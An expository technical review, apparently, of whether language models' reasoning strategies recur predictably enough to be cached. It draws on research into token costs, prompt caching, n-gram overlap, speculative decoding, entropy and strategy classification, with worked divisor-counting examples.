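# Whether language models' reasoning strategies are predictable enough to be cached and reused

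## What it would mean to cache a reasoning strategy

A reasoning cache stores problem-solving strategies from a language model's earlier work and has a rule for finding the one that suits a new problem. The idea comes from computing, where programs save the results of slow operations to avoid repeating them. Whether it works for language models depends on how much their reasoning repeats from one problem to the next, and on whether a system can tell which stored strategy fits a new problem.

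### Tokens, traces and their price

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. It writes one token at a time, and each token takes another round of computation. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write at length before it answers. It restates the problem, tries an approach, checks a calculation, and sometimes drops the approach and starts over. This text is the reasoning trace, which many researchers call the chain of thought. *Metacognitive Reuse* (Didolkar, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) uses the two terms interchangeably. A strategy is the method a trace follows, without the problem's particular numbers and names.

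OpenAI released its first reasoning models, the o1 series, in September 2024. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the software developer Willison picked out "reasoning tokens", which customers paid for but could not see, as the most interesting new feature. Requests took from a few seconds to several minutes. Customers still pay for reasoning tokens they cannot see. According to OpenAI's guide for programmers, *Reasoning models*, a model may write from a few hundred to tens of thousands of these tokens, depending on the problem. In the guide's sample bill, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens were used for reasoning, leaving 162 for the visible answer.

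Output tokens also cost more than input tokens. OpenAI's *Pricing* lists GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship, at 10 dollars per million input tokens and 50 dollars per million output tokens. At those rates, a 20,000-token trace costs one dollar to generate, while a 75-token question costs less than a tenth of a cent to process.

Some of that dollar may pay for work the model has done before. Didolkar and colleagues give the example of a model that derives the formula for a finite geometric series while solving one problem, then derives it again for the next problem that needs it. They say models also keep redoing unit conversions and splits into cases. This repetition takes time and money, and it fills some of the limited text a model can work with at once, leaving less room to explore the new part of the problem.

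### Hits, misses and false hits

Each entry in a cache has a key, the label the system uses to look it up. When a request arrives, the system compares it with the stored keys. The lookup is a hit if it returns an entry that fits the request, and a false hit if it returns one that does not. If it finds nothing, the lookup is a miss, and the system does the work in full.

Which of these the system gets depends on how strictly it compares keys. *Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (Chakraborty, Nath and colleagues, 2025) describes a shopping agent, a program that uses a language model to operate a web shop. The agent receives two instructions, one to buy 12 AAA batteries from Amazon and one to buy a USB-C cable from Amazon. A cache that requires an exact match misses on the second instruction because the words differ. The other common design turns each text into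 an embedding, a list of numbers that lies close to the lists for texts of similar meaning, and counts a hit when two embeddings are closer than some threshold. The embeddings of these two instructions are close enough that the cache returns the response stored for the first, so the customer gets batteries instead of a cable.

A false hit does more harm than a miss, which wastes only the lookup, and the returned entry may not look wrong. Tightening the threshold turns some false hits into misses but also rejects some good hits. No threshold can separate the right entry from the wrong one when both are equally close to the request.

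### Four things a system can store

People use "caching" for several practices around language models, and an argument for one of them is often no argument for another.

The simplest thing to cache is a finished answer. This works whenever two requests need the same response, whether they match word for word or only in meaning. Chakraborty and colleagues distinguish both cases from requests that share a structure but need different responses, like the battery and cable requests. A stored answer is useless for these, however good the matching, because the cache does not contain the answer to the new question.

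Commercial "prompt caching" stores the processed text of a repeated prompt, not a reasoning strategy. As a model reads, it computes internal values, called keys and values, that let it refer back to earlier tokens. (These keys are unrelated to the lookup keys above.) A KV cache saves them so that a later request with the same opening need not process that opening again. OpenAI requires the opening to be identical up to the point of reuse, so if a timestamp in the first line changes, nothing after it can be reused. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* sets the same condition and adds that the cache has no effect on the generation of output tokens. Caching therefore lowers the cost of reading the prompt but does not reduce the reasoning that follows. Suppose that a company sends 10,000 tokens of standing instructions with every question, and that each question produces a 20,000-token trace. At GPT-6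 Astra's prices, caching the instructions lowers their cost from ten cents to one, but the trace still costs a dollar.

A system can also keep an intermediate result within one problem. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) gives the example of a calculation in three steps: derive a formula, substitute the given values, and compute the final quantity. If only the last step goes wrong, a new attempt can start from the substituted formula instead of from the beginning. But it is hard to know whether the first two results are safe to reuse. A check may pass a wrong result, so that every later attempt builds on the error, and even a correct result may leave out an assumption that the next step needs. Keeping the whole trace preserves the assumptions, but also any unnoticed mistakes.

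Liu and colleagues calculate how fast such errors accumulate. Let α be the probability that a result that passed its check is wrong, given that everything before it was right. The probability that every kept result in a chain of N steps is right is then at most (1 − α)ᴺ, or about 37 percent when α is one percent and N is 100. More retries cannot raise this limit, because a retry happens only when the check rejects something. Raising it requires better generation or a better check. Checking also uses computation, so avoiding a restart does not necessarily save computation overall.

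The remaining possibility is to store a strategy that serves many problems, and "reasoning cache" here means only this kind of store. Didolkar and colleagues, whose version is a handbook of short written instructions, distinguish declarative knowledge, about what is true, from procedural knowledge, about how to do something. A stored answer is declarative, whereas a strategy is procedural and still has to be carried out. Names for these stores vary. Kim, Wu and Tambe (2026), in *AgenticCache*, sort existing systems into KV caches, "context caches" of prompts with their responses, and "template caches" of plans for recurring kinds of task. The template cache is the closest to a reasoning cache.

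### Counting the divisors of 196 and 144

*CPU-ARC* (Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues, 2026), a paper about turning reasoning traces into reusable programs, opens with a problem from a mathematics benchmark: how many positive whole-number divisors does 196 have? The trace first breaks 196 into prime factors, 2² × 7². It then uses the rule that a number with prime factorisation p₁^a₁ × p₂^a₂ × … has (a₁ + 1)(a₂ + 1)… divisors. The rule holds because a divisor can include each prime from zero times up to that prime's exponent, a, which gives a + 1 choices per prime. For 196, that gives 3 × 3 = 9 divisors: 1, 2, 4, 7, 14, 28, 49, 98 and 196.

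Rewording the question as "How many positive integers evenly divide 196?" doesn't change the solution. Replacing 196 with 144 in the original wording keeps the method the same but changes the numbers in it.

| Step (fixed) | Values for 196 | Values for 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Factorise into primes | 2² × 7² | 2⁴ × 3² |
| Read off the exponents | 2 and 2 | 4 and 2 |
| Add one to each | 3 and 3 | 5 and 3 |
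| Multiply | 9 | 15 |

The left-hand column is the strategy, and it is the only part that can be reused for all three questions. A store of finished answers could handle the rewording if it matched by meaning, but it doesn't contain the answer for 144, which is 15. An embedding might well place the 144 question close enough to the original for the store to return 9 instead. Prompt caching would do nothing for a question this short, and it would not shorten the reasoning even for a long one. The factorisation 2² × 7² is a correct intermediate result, but it is no use for 144.

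Belcak and colleagues call problems "equirational" if the same reasoning solves them, and they separate the search for a solution from its execution. Once a model has found the rule about exponents, applying it to another number takes little more than arithmetic. A cache can save the model the search for the method, but each new number still has to be factorised. This is easy for 144, which is 16 × 9, but may be infeasible for a number of several hundred digits. An ordinary program may execute the method with far less compute than a language model.

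Extracting the left-hand column from a single trace also takes some care. Both 196 and 144 have two distinct prime factors, so a strategy stored as "add one to each of the two exponents and multiply the pair" would give the right answer for both. It would fail on 30, which is 2 × 3 × 5 and has eight divisors. The stored strategy has to cover every prime factor, however many there are, but the trace for 196 is consistent with either version.

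### Four premises

The claim that reasoning can be cached looks like a single claim, but it rests on four premises.

1. Strategies recur: the same method serves many of the problems that arrive.
2. The question alone reveals which strategy applies.
3. The stored strategy remains correct on the new problem.
4. The saving exceeds the cost of storing, finding and applying the strategy.

A cache helps only if strategies recur. If each research problem needs its own method, every lookup misses, even if the questions make the needed method obvious and every stored method is sound and takes little compute to fetch. Recurrence depends on the model as well as on the problems. One can also count the divisors of 196 by pairing them off (1 × 196, 2 × 98, 4 × 49, 7 × 28, 14 × 14), which again gives nine. If a model factorises in one trace and pairs off divisors in the next, its reasoning is not predictable,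 but a cache could still supply one good method both times, so predictability and reusability are different properties.

The second premise matters because the lookup normally happens before any reasoning. Compare "How many divisors does 144 have?" with "How many divisors of 144 are perfect squares?" The wording is nearly the same, but the second question allows only even exponents in the prime factorization, so the count drops to 3 × 2 = 6. Differently worded questions can also need the same strategy. A gardener who asks how many different lengths of row would let her plant 144 tulips in equal rows is asking for the number of divisors. In other problems, the right method becomes clear only halfway through, after a first attempt has failed or some algebra has exposed a special case. The cache may then contain a correct strategy that takes little compute to use, but the system would have to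 do much of the reasoning to find it.

A cached strategy can give a wrong answer even when the lookup works correctly. For example, the sum of the infinite series 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … is 1/(1 − r), where r is the ratio of each term to the one before, so the sum is 2. Applied to 1 + 2 + 4 + …, the same formula gives −1, although the sum grows without limit. The formula holds only when r is between −1 and 1, and a reasoning trace that covered only such series may not mention this condition. A correct plan can also become wrong when circumstances change. Kim and colleagues, who work on agents in simulated physical environments, point out that a cached plan to go and grasp an object fails if another agent has already picked it up.

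Belcak and colleagues state their own version of this premise as two assumptions. The first is that every solvable problem has a program that, with help from a small language model, gives the right answer on all equirational variants. The second is that a model can construct this program from the one problem and its trace. A variant counts as equirational only if the same reasoning solves it, so the strategy is correct on these variants almost by definition. It remains open whether a given new problem belongs to this class, and whether one solved example is enough to determine which problems do. The infinite series example shows how this can go wrong, since both questions have the same form but only one belongs to the class.

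Belcak and colleagues give the basic calculation for when caching saves money. Let *B* be the one-time cost of building an entry, *S* the cost of solving a problem from scratch and *C* the cost of answering it from the cache. If *S* is larger than *C*, the entry pays for itself after *B*/(*S* − *C*) uses. With invented figures of 2 dollars to build, 11 cents to solve and 1 cent to reuse, that takes 20 uses. A strategy that came up only ten times would then lose money, even if it were easy to recognise and gave the right answer every time. Short problems are the hardest to save on. A 100-token trace costs half a cent at GPT-6 Astra's prices, so the lookup has to cost less than that to save anything. The calculation also covers only successful uses. Every miss adds the price of a lookup to the full price of solving the problem, and a false hit adds whatever loss the wrong answer causes.

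## How much of the wording of reasoning repeats

It is hard to measure directly whether strategies recur, because someone first has to decide when two traces follow the same method. Repeated wording is easier to measure because a program can count the phrases. Several research groups have done this, mostly to make models faster, and found a great deal of repetition. Much of it occurs within a single trace or between traces on the same problem, so it is limited evidence about caching.

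### Counting repeated phrases

An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive tokens. A run of two is a bigram, and a run of four is a 4-gram. Here are the openings of two invented traces, with each word or number treated as one token:

- okay so let me count the divisors of 196 by factorising it
- okay so let me count the divisors of 196 by pairing them

Each opening has 12 tokens, which form 11 bigrams and nine 4-grams. The first ten tokens are identical, so the two openings share nine bigrams and seven 4-grams. In *Accelerated Test-Time Scaling with Model-Free Speculative Sampling*, Song, Dingliwal and colleagues (2025) define overlap as the percentage of n-grams that appear at least twice in a set of traces, counting every copy. By that definition, the bigram overlap is 82 percent (18 of 22) and the 4-gram overlap is 78 percent (14 of 18), even though the two traces are about to use different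 methods.

Song and colleagues measured the overlap in traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model trained on the output of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The problems came from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students. Across 16 traces, up to 97 percent of bigrams and 80 percent of 4-grams recurred. With two traces, over 90 percent of bigrams already recurred.

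The 16 traces behind these overlap figures very probably answer the same problem. Song and colleagues call them "multiple solutions" and count traces per problem in their other experiments, although they don't explicitly say so for the overlap figures. Traces on one problem share its names, numbers and formulas. A reasoning cache has to help with new problems, where most of these will be different, so the high overlap may not carry over.

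The measure also counts repeats inside one trace. If a model wrote the first opening above twice in a row, 22 of the resulting 23 bigrams would appear twice, giving an overlap of 96 percent without a second trace. Real traces also repeat themselves. *R-KV* (Cai, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), a paper on shrinking the KV cache, shows a trace in which the model has to calculate 10 percent of a class of 30 students. It finds the answer, 3, and then goes back over the question 13 times, using another 581 words. The question and its instructions total 102 words.

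We also don't know what ordinary text would score. Any long piece of English repeats word pairs such as "of the" and "in the", and the more text there is in the pool, the more pairs turn up twice. Song and colleagues give no figure for novels or news articles, so we can't tell from their data how much of the 97 percent is peculiar to reasoning. Cai and colleagues compare the models' output with the reference solutions to two sets of mathematics problems. Single words and word pairs were on average five to seven times as frequent in the models' output. But that output was also eight to 14 times as long, and a longer text on the same subject will use the same words more often, whatever its style. I don't think much follows from comparing texts of such different lengths.

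### Guessing the next tokens

A stricter test is whether earlier text predicts what a model writes next. Speculative decoding, a technique for speeding up language models, provides such a test as a by-product. It relies on the fact that a model writes one token per round of computation but can check a whole run of proposed tokens in a single round. It works like this:

1. A drafter proposes the next few tokens. The drafter can be a smaller model, or a program that looks for the latest tokens in some earlier text and copies what followed them there.
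2. The large model checks all the proposed tokens in one pass.
3. It keeps the proposed tokens up to the first one that it would not have written, supplies its own token at that point, and the cycle starts again.

Suppose the second invented trace has reached "count the", and a drafter copies "divisors of 196 by factorising it" from the first trace. The model accepts "divisors of 196 by" but rejects "factorising" and produces "pairing" instead, which is where the two methods diverge. The accepted length is four, and one pass has produced five tokens. The average accepted length therefore measures how well the drafter's source predicts the model's text.

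Reasoning models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so the check on proposed tokens has to preserve those probabilities. Let *p* be the model's probability for a proposed token and *q* the drafter's. If *q* is no larger than *p*, the model accepts the token. Otherwise it accepts with probability *p*/*q*, and after a rejection it draws a replacement from the tokens the drafter rated too low. Suppose the model gives "factorising" a probability of 0.6 and "pairing" 0.4, while the drafter gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The model accepts a proposed "factorising" two times out of three, so the word appears with probability 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6, the same as without a drafter. The technique therefore saves time without changing the quality of the answers.

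The acceptance rate can also overstate how predictable a model is. If the model chooses between two methods with odds of 60 to 40, a drafter with the same odds would have every proposal accepted, even though nobody could have known beforehand which method the model would choose. Song and colleagues use this by storing probabilities instead of single tokens.

Accepted length here counts all tokens produced per pass, so a model without a drafter scores 1. On AIME, a single trace that could draw only on its own earlier text scored 3.07. When the model wrote 16 traces in sequence, each able to draw on the earlier ones as well, the average rose only to 3.46, so most of the benefit was already available within a single trace.

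Song and colleagues also tried the method on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model. When the model wrote four solutions at once, the method scored 2.65 on AIME, compared with 2.57 for the reasoning model. On a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 2.39, compared with 2.74 for the reasoning model. Reasoning traces were therefore not consistently easier to predict than ordinary worked solutions.

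### A trace's own history and other sources

Dai and Dong (2026), in *Trajectory-Retrieval Speculative Decoding*, separate the sources that Song and colleagues' overlap figure lumps together. They had three models write out solutions and then asked, position by position, how many of the next tokens each of four sources would have predicted:

- the trace's own earlier text;
- a trace by the same model on another problem of the same kind, cut to the same length;
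- the trace's own earlier text with its blocks in a different order;
- plain token frequencies, which ignore the context.

For the first three sources, the program looks for a place where the last four tokens occurred before, allowing one difference, and proposes the tokens that came next. Each model had 100 code-debugging problems, 24 mathematics problems and 24 creative-writing prompts. The table gives the average number of correctly predicted tokens. A source that predicts nothing scores 0 here, so the numbers are not on the same scale as Song and colleagues'.

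| Task | Model | Own history | Other problem | Own history, reordered | Token frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3-8B | 1.218 | 0.014 | 0.016 | 0.066 |
| Code | Mistral-24B | 2.727 | 0.007 | 0.033 | 0.059 |
| Code | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.061 | 0.005 | 0.024 | 0.054 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3-8B | 1.062 | 0.004 | 0.016 | 0.063 |
| Mathematics | Mistral-24B | 1.189 | 0.004 | 0.027 | 0.071 |
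| Mathematics | Llama-3.1-8B | 2.238 | 0.014 | 0.054 | 0.076 |
| Writing | Qwen3-8B | 0.027 | 0.002 | under 0.001 | 0.054 |
| Writing | Mistral-24B | 0.185 | under 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.044 |
| Writing | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.328 | 0.002 | 0.012 | 0.056 |

In code and mathematics, a trace's own history predicts about one to three tokens ahead, while a trace on another problem predicts almost nothing. The other problem's trace does worse even than token frequencies, partly because a lookup without a match scores zero, whereas the frequency table always gives a prediction. Mistral-24B and Llama-3.1-8B are not reasoning models, but an earlier round of measurements found the same pattern in one that is, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B. In mathematics, a trace's own history predicted 0.82 tokens ahead, compared with 0.0025 from a trace on another problem.

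Llama's average in mathematics was originally 7.03 because several of its traces had fallen into loops, which are predictable but contain nothing worth caching. One trace repeats the same four-sentence argument about an angle more than a dozen times. Dai and Dong removed seven such traces, which lowered the average to 2.238.

The writing rows come closest to the missing comparison with ordinary text. Qwen's stories repeat so little that token frequencies predict them better than their own earlier text does. High repetition seems to come with technical work, which has to reuse the same variable names and expressions.

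Dai and Dong ran 24 of the code problems twice with different random seeds to test whether the advantage comes from the trace or from the problem. For Qwen, a trace's own history predicted 2.08 tokens and the second run predicted 1.27. For Mistral, the figures were 1.44 and 0.86. For Llama, the second run did better, with 1.11 against 0.82, though with 24 problems the uncertainty ranges overlap widely. The matching rule was slightly different here, so these numbers are only roughly comparable with those in the table. Still, a second run on the same problem predicts about one token, while a run on another problem predicts about a hundredth of a token. Most of the wording that traces share seems to come from the problem.

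This is discouraging for caching text across problems. A single other trace is a very small library, though, and a real cache might hold thousands. Song and colleagues also tested a drafter with a larger library, built from 4,000 samples of a public reasoning dataset. For single traces it averaged 1.73 tokens per pass, while two simple drafters without a library averaged 1.65 and 1.83. The three programs differ in other ways too, but the library gave no obvious advantage. The strategies may still recur in different words, but testing that requires comparing the methods rather than the wording.

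A small model can predict much of the predictable text without a store. When Qwen3-0.6B, which is less than a tenth the size of Qwen3-8B, drafted for it on the code problems, the accepted length was 2.38 tokens. Adding lookups in the trace's own history raised this by 0.17. For Mistral and Llama, whose small drafters had accepted lengths of 3.15 and 2.82, the lookups added about 0.02. The small drafters got the next token wrong at only 21, 10 and 15 percent of positions for Qwen, Mistral and Llama. The lookups were least useful at these positions, where they supplied the right token in 22, 11 and 9 percent of the cases in which one was available.

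### Where the uncertainty lies

Researchers measure how undecided a model is at a given position by the entropy of its next token:

H = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v)

The sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary, and p(v) is the probability the model assigns to *v*. If only two tokens are possible and they are equally likely, the entropy is 1 bit. If one has a probability of 99 percent and the other 1 percent, the entropy is 0.08 bits.

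Most tokens in reasoning traces have low entropy. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) reports that the 60 percent of tokens with the lowest entropy contribute almost nothing to the total entropy. According to *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025), word endings, pieces of code and parts of formulas are nearly certain once the model has begun them, while the uncertain tokens are often connecting words such as "wait", "however", "thus" and "since". The paper calls the uncertain tokens "forking tokens" because the reasoning can branch there, as it does after "by" in the invented traces.

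Training results suggest that high-entropy tokens matter disproportionately. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) summarises the finding that roughly 20 percent of tokens have high entropy, and that reinforcement learning on only those tokens works as well as learning from all of them.

But a model can be unsure which word to use even when its method is settled. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identified planning tokens by their function of setting the strategy, and compared them with the 30 percent of tokens that had the highest entropy. More than half of the planning tokens were in this high-entropy group, but they made up less than a tenth of it. The rest of the group was mostly variations in phrasing or calculation that left the approach unchanged. These figures imply that planning tokens are less than 6 percent of all tokens,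 since those in the high-entropy group are under 3 percent of all tokens and account for more than half of the planning tokens.

So a trace could be predictable in 94 percent of its tokens even if its strategy is hard to predict. Ten forks with two branches each allow 1,024 different routes. Conversely, a model that words the same method differently each time will look unpredictable even though its strategy repeats. N-gram overlap is therefore weak evidence of whether strategies recur.

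Researchers disagree about how to interpret entropy. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* argues that the usual figure mixes up three kinds of choice: roughly, the stock phrasing ("scaffolding"), where the reasoning goes next ("routing") and the substance ("content"). *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds no agreement in the literature on whether high-entropy tokens mark real forks in the reasoning or only a model's uncertainty. A model with too little training on a kind of task may be uncertain at every token. There is good evidence that uncertainty is concentrated in a minority of tokens, but much weaker evidence that the strategy is decided at those tokens.

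### Repeated steps and surplus steps

A high share of unnecessary steps is not evidence that caching would work, because a step can be unnecessary without repeating anything. A model that has worked out from the prime factors of 196 that it has nine divisors may go on to list them all as a check, which produces new text even though the model already had the answer. Repeated steps can also be necessary, as when a model factorises 196 by dividing by 2 twice and then by 7 twice.

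Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, measured the surplus. They took traces that ended in a correct answer and split each into steps, at paragraph breaks and before sentences opening with words like "So", "Wait" or "However". Segments of fewer than 12 words went into the step before. Then they gave the model only the first step of its own trace, forced it to stop thinking and asked for the answer. They repeated this with the first two steps, the first three, and so on. If *k*\* is the smallest number of steps that yields the correct answer and *N* the number in the full trace, the redundancy is

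ρ = 1 − *k*\*/*N*

A trace of 20 steps that yields the right answer after four has a redundancy of 80 percent.

Sixty of the problems came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 150 came from MATH-500, a set of competition problems at five levels of difficulty. Four models each wrote three traces per problem, and 1,880 of the 2,520 traces were correct. Average redundancy ranged from 61 to 93 percent. In six of the eight combinations of model and problem set, the first step alone was enough for at least half of the correct traces.

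| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | MATH-500, hardest level | MATH-500, outside judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.8% | 69.0% | 58.9% | 58.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 92.5% | 91.0% | 84.7% | 60.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 67.5% | 61.3% | 46.1% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 90.6% | 90.9% | 82.6% | 31.0% |

The last column comes from a repeat of the test in which another model, GPT-4o mini, read the partial trace and gave the answer. Its figures ranged from 31 to 60 percent over both problem sets. The gap between the two tests is largest for Qwen3, which could apparently answer from openings that did not contain enough for another model. This points to a weakness in the main measure. Its count starts at one step, so a problem that the model could solve with no written reasoning also gets a high score. The first step then appears to supply all the reasoning needed, even if it only restates the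 question.

A system also couldn't simply cut 61 to 93 percent of the steps. Zhai and colleagues found each stopping point by comparing the forced answers with the known solution, which isn't available for a new question. They left out incorrect traces, where further reasoning might have helped. The models also needed more steps on harder questions, averaging between 16 and 32 on the hardest level, compared with one to five on the easiest.

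Zhai and colleagues attribute the surplus to training that rewards a correct answer regardless of length. In their mathematical model, a solver needs *K* successful moves, and each attempt succeeds with probability *p*. They claim to prove that no solver with a finite expected number of steps can be optimal under such a reward. That seems too strong, because a solver that can tell when it has made *K* successful moves can stop then, after *K*/*p* attempts on average, and collect the full reward. Their proof uses a solver that tracks its successes this way. The argument still supports the weaker claim that such a reward gives a model no reason to stop early, and that a model unsure whether it has finished gains by continuing.

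If a model could safely skip the surplus reasoning by stopping sooner, it would save much of the computation without storing anything, and a reasoning cache would have to use less computation than the shortened trace. In the earlier break-even example, an entry broke even after 20 uses. If stopping sooner cut the computation needed to solve a problem from scratch by 70 percent, the same entry would need 87 uses.

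## Whether similar problems get similar strategies

A reasoning trace on one problem predicts almost none of the wording of a trace on another, but both could still follow the same strategy. To test this, researchers label each trace with its strategy and check how well the question predicts the label, though the result depends heavily on the labels they choose.

### Measuring the predictability of a strategy

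The entropy formula for tokens also works for strategies. If *S* is the strategy, H(S) is the uncertainty about it before anyone has read the question. The conditional entropy is the uncertainty that remains, on average, after reading the question *Q*:

H(S | Q) = −Σ p(q) Σ p(s | q) log₂ p(s | q)

The outer sum runs over questions and the inner sum over strategies. The difference, H(S) − H(S | Q), is the information the question gives about the strategy.

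Suppose that half of a model's questions ask for the number of divisors of a number, and half ask for the sum of an infinite series. On divisor questions, the model factorises the number nine times out of ten and otherwise pairs off the divisors. On series questions, it uses the formula nine times out of ten and otherwise adds terms until the total settles. If we know the kind of question, our uncertainty about the strategy is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or 0.47 bits. If we don't, the uncertainty is one bit higher, because we also have to guess which of the two kinds it is.

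These figures depend on how finely the strategies are described. A coarser description might include only whether a trace applies a general rule (factorising, the series formula) or works case by case (pairing off, adding terms). A finer one might also include the first step. For example, half of the factorising traces might start with the smallest prime and half with a convenient split such as 4 × 49, and the model might recall the series formula half the time and derive it the other half.

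| Description | H(S) | H(S \| Q) | Uncertainty removed | Best guess is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule or case by case | 0.47 bits | 0.47 bits | 0% | 90% |
| Method | 1.47 bits | 0.47 bits | 68% | 90% |
| Method and opening move | 2.37 bits | 1.37 bits | 42% | 45% |

The middle row is the useful one for a cache. With the coarse labels, a guess is right 90 percent of the time, but only because one label dominates everywhere, and "apply a general rule" doesn't specify which rule. With the fine labels, the best guess is usually wrong, but this hardly matters because one stored entry on factorising would work for whichever opening move the model makes.

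A model may use different strategies even when it is given the same problem twice. Mondorf and Plank (2024), in *Comparing Inferential Strategies of Humans and Large Language Models in Deductive Reasoning*, gave five models 12 logic puzzles about coloured marbles, five times each, and had two annotators label all 300 responses. On one puzzle, Llama-2-70B first assumed that a certain marble was in the box and followed the consequences. With a different random seed, it built a chain of if-then statements instead. Models also differed in how often they used each strategy. Zephyr-7B started from an assumption in 60 percent of its responses, while Llama-2-70B built chains in 50 percent. These models are old and were bad at the puzzles (the best reasoned soundly in 32 percent of its responses), so the percentages may not apply to current models.

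### Six styles of reasoning

Mondorf and Plank took their strategies from research on human reasoners. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The CoT Encyclopedia*, derived theirs from the traces themselves. They collected responses from three reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (Distill-R1 below), QwQ-32B and s1.1-32B. The questions came from GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) and MATH-500. The procedure has five steps:

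1. GPT-4o reads a response and proposes criteria for describing its reasoning, each with two opposite patterns, such as top-down and bottom-up. This produced 4,057 criteria.
2. A program computes an embedding of each criterion together with its two patterns.
3. A clustering program merges criteria whose embeddings are close. A measure of how well the clusters separate led to six clusters, and the most central criterion in each one represents the rest.
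4. GPT-4o writes a rubric for each of the six criteria, with definitions and examples.
5. GPT-4o uses the rubrics to assign each response one of the two patterns on every criterion.

Each response gets six two-way labels, which allow 64 combinations. The table shows the percentage of Distill-R1's responses that received the second pattern of each pair.

| Criterion | Patterns | GPQA-Diamond | MMLU-Redux | MATH-500 |
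|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical perspective | top-down / bottom-up | 75.8 | 32.7 | 36.8 |
| Scope of approach | focused / broad | 15.2 | 43.6 | 55.6 |
| Reasoning type | inductive / deductive | 23.7 | 8.9 | 10.4 |
| Idea development | sequential / parallel | 30.3 | 27.4 | 17.0 |
| Verification focus | data-driven / hypothesis-driven | 60.1 | 87.5 | 69.6 |
| Clarification approach | iterative / immediate | 7.6 | 23.2 | 14.4 |

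Four annotators each checked 25 responses. They judged the criteria and the resulting analyses reasonable in 92 to 97 percent of cases, compared with 51 percent for an older, fixed list of behaviours (verifying, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards). But only one annotator saw each response, so we can't tell whether two people would agree. The annotators also judged finished analyses instead of choosing labels themselves, and a plausible label is easy to accept. Some labels look odd. GPT-4o called only 10 percent of Distill-R1's mathematics responses deductive, although one would expect deduction in mathematics.

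### What an R-squared of 0.405 shows

Lee and colleagues then tested whether similar questions get similar strategies. They used embeddings to measure the similarity between questions and between their strategies, and fitted a regression. Question similarity explained about 40 percent of the variation in strategy similarity (R² = 0.405, a correlation of about 0.64). This figure does not measure how often a lookup would find the right strategy.

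Strategies varied less as the questions became more alike. This supports caching more than the R² does, because only the closest matches need to be reliable for a cache to work.

The regression used only correct responses, which probably makes strategies look more predictable than they are, and a cache would also have to handle questions the model gets wrong. *TRACES* (2026), a paper on stopping reasoning early, labels each step of a trace by type and finds that the mix of types has higher entropy in incorrect traces than in correct ones. This measures variety within a trace rather than between problems, but it suggests that the excluded traces were less regular.

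Differences between the benchmarks could also produce a correlation. Two science questions tend to resemble each other more than either resembles an algebra problem. If science questions also tended to get one strategy and algebra problems another, similar questions would get similar strategies even if nothing about a question except its benchmark helped predict its strategy. The table does show such differences, with bottom-up reasoning twice as common on GPQA-Diamond as on the other two benchmarks.

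But these differences seem too small to explain the result. From the percentages in the table, two random Distill-R1 responses from the same benchmark would agree on about 3.9 or 4.0 of the six labels, and two from different benchmarks would agree on 3.6 to 3.9. If the six labels vary independently, that gap accounts for at most about 3 percent of the variation in agreement, far less than 40 percent. The calculation isn't conclusive, because Lee and colleagues compared embeddings instead of counting matching labels. They also observe that the criteria GPT-4o proposes depend more on the benchmark than on the model, so the benchmark could affect the embeddings in ways that the labels don't capture. A separate R² for each benchmark would answer the question, but they report one figure for all three.

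A bigger problem is that the labels are so broad. A trace that counts the divisors of 196 by factorising and one that pairs them off could both be labelled top-down, focused and sequential. Like the coarse description in the first row of the entropy table, the six labels may be predictable, but a cache that returned "top-down, focused, sequential" would not give the model the rule about exponents.

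### Predicting the style from the question

Lee and colleagues also trained a classifier for each criterion to predict, from the question alone, which of the two patterns would work better. They took the training labels from questions that a model had answered correctly and tested the classifiers on questions it had got wrong. They used the three benchmarks and two sets of safety questions, XSTest and WildGuard, which had their own criteria. The classifiers were right 70 to 84 percent of the time when trained and tested on the same benchmark, and 66 to 80 percent of the time when trained on other benchmarks.

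Lee and colleagues compare these figures with the 50 percent expected from random guessing. Always guessing the more common pattern is a tougher baseline. Averaged over the six criteria, that pattern accounts for 74 to 81 percent of the labels, depending on the model and benchmark. The classifiers were predicting the best pattern rather than the usual one, so their labels may be distributed differently. But if their labels are similarly lopsided, the classifiers learned little from the question.

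The researchers then told the models to follow the predicted patterns. On GPQA-Diamond, accuracy rose from 72.7 to 81.0 percent, the largest gain on the five benchmarks; the smallest was 2.5 points. A single set of patterns for the whole benchmark had already raised accuracy to 79.1 percent, so choosing patterns for each question added 1.9 points. A single set also produced most of the increase in safe responses. On XSTest, the share of safe responses rose from 91.1 to 94.0 percent with one set and to 95.5 percent with patterns chosen for each question. On WildGuard, it rose from 89.1 percent to 92.9 and 95.4 percent, respectively.

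The models retried only the questions they had initially got wrong or answered unsafely. A system in use has no labels showing which answers are wrong, and new instructions might turn some right answers into wrong ones. Even without any instruction about style, retries fixed 10 to 47 percent of the failures, depending on the benchmark, compared with 18 to 69 percent when the patterns fitted the question.

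### How training shapes style

A model's style also depends on the format of the questions it was trained on. Lee and colleagues trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on the same kind of mathematics problems, some in multiple-choice form and some with free-form answers. To test the effect of subject, they kept the multiple-choice format and compared training on mathematics with training on general knowledge and common sense.

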